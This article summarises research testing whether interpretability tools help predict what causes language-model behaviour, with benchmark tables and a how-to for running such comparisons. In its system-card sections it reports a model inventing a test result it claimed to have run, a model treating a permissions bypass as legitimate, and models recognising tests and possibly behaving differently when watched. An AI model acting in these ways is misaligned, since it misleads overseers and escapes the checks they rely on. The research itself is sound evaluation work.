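- With the NLA, each call returns descriptions of the activations at up to 32 tokens.
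- With the SAE, each call returns the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens.

The predictor may only read activations, not edit the prompt or steer the model. Editing the prompt would mean running the experiment instead of predicting its result, and steering would come close to that.

These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B with predictors from three companies.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
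|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either.

The researchers tried many ways to make the tools help. They allowed two or ten calls instead of five, and 16 or 64 tokens per call instead of 32. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's descriptions of every token at once. They rewrote the prompts by hand, then left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to optimise the prompts and settings for each tool. They also removed the filters on the claims. None of these changes produced any uplift over the transcript alone. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before it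 answered raised the transcript-only score to 0.87, but the tools still gave no uplift.

Asking the model about itself didn't clearly beat having another model read the transcript either. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on CHIVE's results to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly, but only to within 0.03 AUROC of Opus reading the same transcripts. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so they found no evidence that a model uses private knowledge of itself.

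### A case where the NLA helped

A user asked Gemma to explain an animation script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`.

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Its description of the range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses, often after correct arithmetic.

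CHIVE's agent tried a series of edits to find out why.

| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two parameters do | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

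The parameter names are clearly the main cause of the error, which depends on having both of them. The surrounding code makes no difference. When the predictor used the NLA on this transcript, one description of the model was "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor work out that renaming the parameters would remove the error.

The absence of a concept from the NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required answers in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can generate text, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25, and the recommendation didn't change. In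 the second case, Gemma wrote about an actor's secret charity work because a headline said that the actor "gave the crew more than expected". The NLA's description of the word "crew" didn't mention charity, so the predictor lowered its probability that changing the word would have an effect from 0.34 to 0.20, but the change did have an effect.

### The missing causal link

Each claim is that some feature of the prompt drives a behaviour. According to *Would this change your answer?*, the tools' outputs almost always describe both the feature and the behaviour, but a reader can usually see both in the transcript already. The reader lacks the connection between them. A language model checked the NLA's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit causal statement for only three, or 0.6%. Checking every token, not just those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

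Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to the transcript. The NLA's descriptions contained at least one such hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The frequency of hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone on the same claims. Combining the two improved on the transcript's AUROC by 0.001.

The NLA did change the predictor's yes-or-no answers, reversing 16% of them on true claims and 10% on false ones. More than four fifths of these reversals were towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, changes that roughly cancel out because the two groups are about the same size. The predictor seems to have treated the absence of a causal statement as evidence of no effect, which is a mistake if the NLA hardly ever produces such statements.

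*Pando* gives some reason to think that a different type of tool would do better. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. They trained some copies to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. A predictor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

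| What the predictor had | No explanation | False explanation | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| And the model's continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| And relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| And the logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| And SAE features | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |

When the model was honest, letting it explain itself worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate each fact's causal effect on the decision. The logit lens and SAEs mostly reflect which facts are in the prompt. The gain was only four or five points, on small models with planted rules. CHIVE tested only tools that read activations, and its read-only rule might exclude relevance patching because taking a gradient is close to making a small intervention.

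### How much the result should count

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, as the activation oracle did on some of AuditBench's models. The researchers attribute this to the way a planted secret stands out. If the word "moon" is active inside a model just before it replies but appears nowhere in the conversation, it is probably the secret. When an ordinary model misreads a function because of its parameter names, nothing stands out, because the cause is already in the prompt.

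Trained methods beat a reader on most of Ivanova and colleagues' chain-of-thought tasks, but unlike CHIVE's predictors, these methods had labelled examples of each behaviour.

CHIVE's behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and anyone who could sample from the model could determine their causes by editing the prompt. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), Marks calls it a fair test and lowers his estimate of the tools' usefulness, but says he expected them to be most useful elsewhere. He has more hope for cases where observing behaviour is not enough. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because the situation looks like a test, and researchers can't easily build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill a person.

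However, some causes were not obvious from the text. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, explaining in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from first place to last, the model chose it only 4 times. Marks thought a tool might reveal that being first in the list influenced the model's choice. A reader suggested that such habits could come directly from correlations in the training data, leaving little internal processing for a tool to detect.

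Another defence is that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. The researchers examined this using four case studies from the original work on NLAs, including the English prompts that got replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were trained before that work came out, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data in its first three guesses every time. An investigator would still have to find out which guess was right, and the tools failed to help with that in CHIVE. The check also doesn't cover cases where nobody has a behaviour to describe yet and people are searching thousands of transcripts for something odd.

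### What a model believed and why it acted

Companies already use these tools in safety reports on new models, often to claim that a model believed X, meaning that it represented X while it did Y. CHIVE tests only claims that X caused Y, meaning that the model would have done Y less often, or not at all, without X. A tool could therefore fail on CHIVE and still detect beliefs well.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case where the tool added something to the transcript. An investigator agent used an NLA on transcripts that other monitoring had flagged. In one of them, someone had written the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The model continued briefly and then refused. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a test, which the model itself never did. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised a test, but says it can't tell whether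 this contributed to the refusal.

Elsewhere, the same report makes a less cautious, causal claim. When asked to search a collection of papers exhaustively, the model stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although the model had 2.43 million left. Anthropic writes that this suggests a mistaken association with an exhausted budget was part of why the model stopped early. A much stronger test would be to change the token count shown to the model and check whether it then searched for longer.

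A claim about what a model believes can also depend on a causal claim. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it thought the bypass was wrong. Timing also matters because many readings come from after the act, and representing a past deception is different from having intended it. The researchers therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence at most, and testing them by changing the prompt or activations where possible. Anthropic does some of this testing, for instance by steering Mythos 5 against its awareness of being graded.

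Most such case studies also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out 11 days after the CHIVE results, doesn't report one in its analysis of the model's internals. The comparison would probably affect its two main examples differently. In the first, the model claimed to have tested a game strategy, and the NLA's descriptions were about inventing the result. A reader could have worked out that the result was invented, because the model had no way to run code, but not whether the model recognised this. In the second, the model spent months of simulated time supporting a lonely user, and the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, so the tool added more here if its descriptions were right.

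### Running the comparison in your own investigation

1. Write down the claim before using the tool, and decide whether it is about belief or cause. For a causal claim, name the edit that would test it and the size of change that would count.
2. Give the transcript to a reader who has no access to the tool, and ask for a probability. Then give the same model, in a fresh session with the same instructions, both the transcript and the tool. If a person does the reading, they should record their answer before seeing the tool's output.
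3. Include claims that are probably false. Otherwise a tool that makes the reader more inclined to say "yes" will look useful.
4. Run the edits, changing one thing at a time and collecting about 30 responses to each version. With Opus 4.6 doing the investigating, CHIVE's evaluation runs cost about $1.90 per behaviour, not counting the cost of running the target model. Cheaper investigators can do it for less than a tenth of what Opus costs.
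5. Compare the two sets of answers claim by claim, with true and false claims counted separately, since a shift towards "no effect" can hide in the average.

A handful of cases is too few to detect a small uplift. If the tool reverses a fraction f of the answers on n claims, and about as many reversals are right as wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is roughly √(f/n). The NLA reversed about 13% of Opus's answers. At that rate, the standard error with 100 claims is 3.6 points, so an uplift of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. With CHIVE's 1,294 claims, the standard error is 1 point.

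If no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model was aware of being tested but didn't say so, it helps to list what the transcript shows separately from what only the tool shows. A colleague who hasn't seen the tool's output can write the transcript list.
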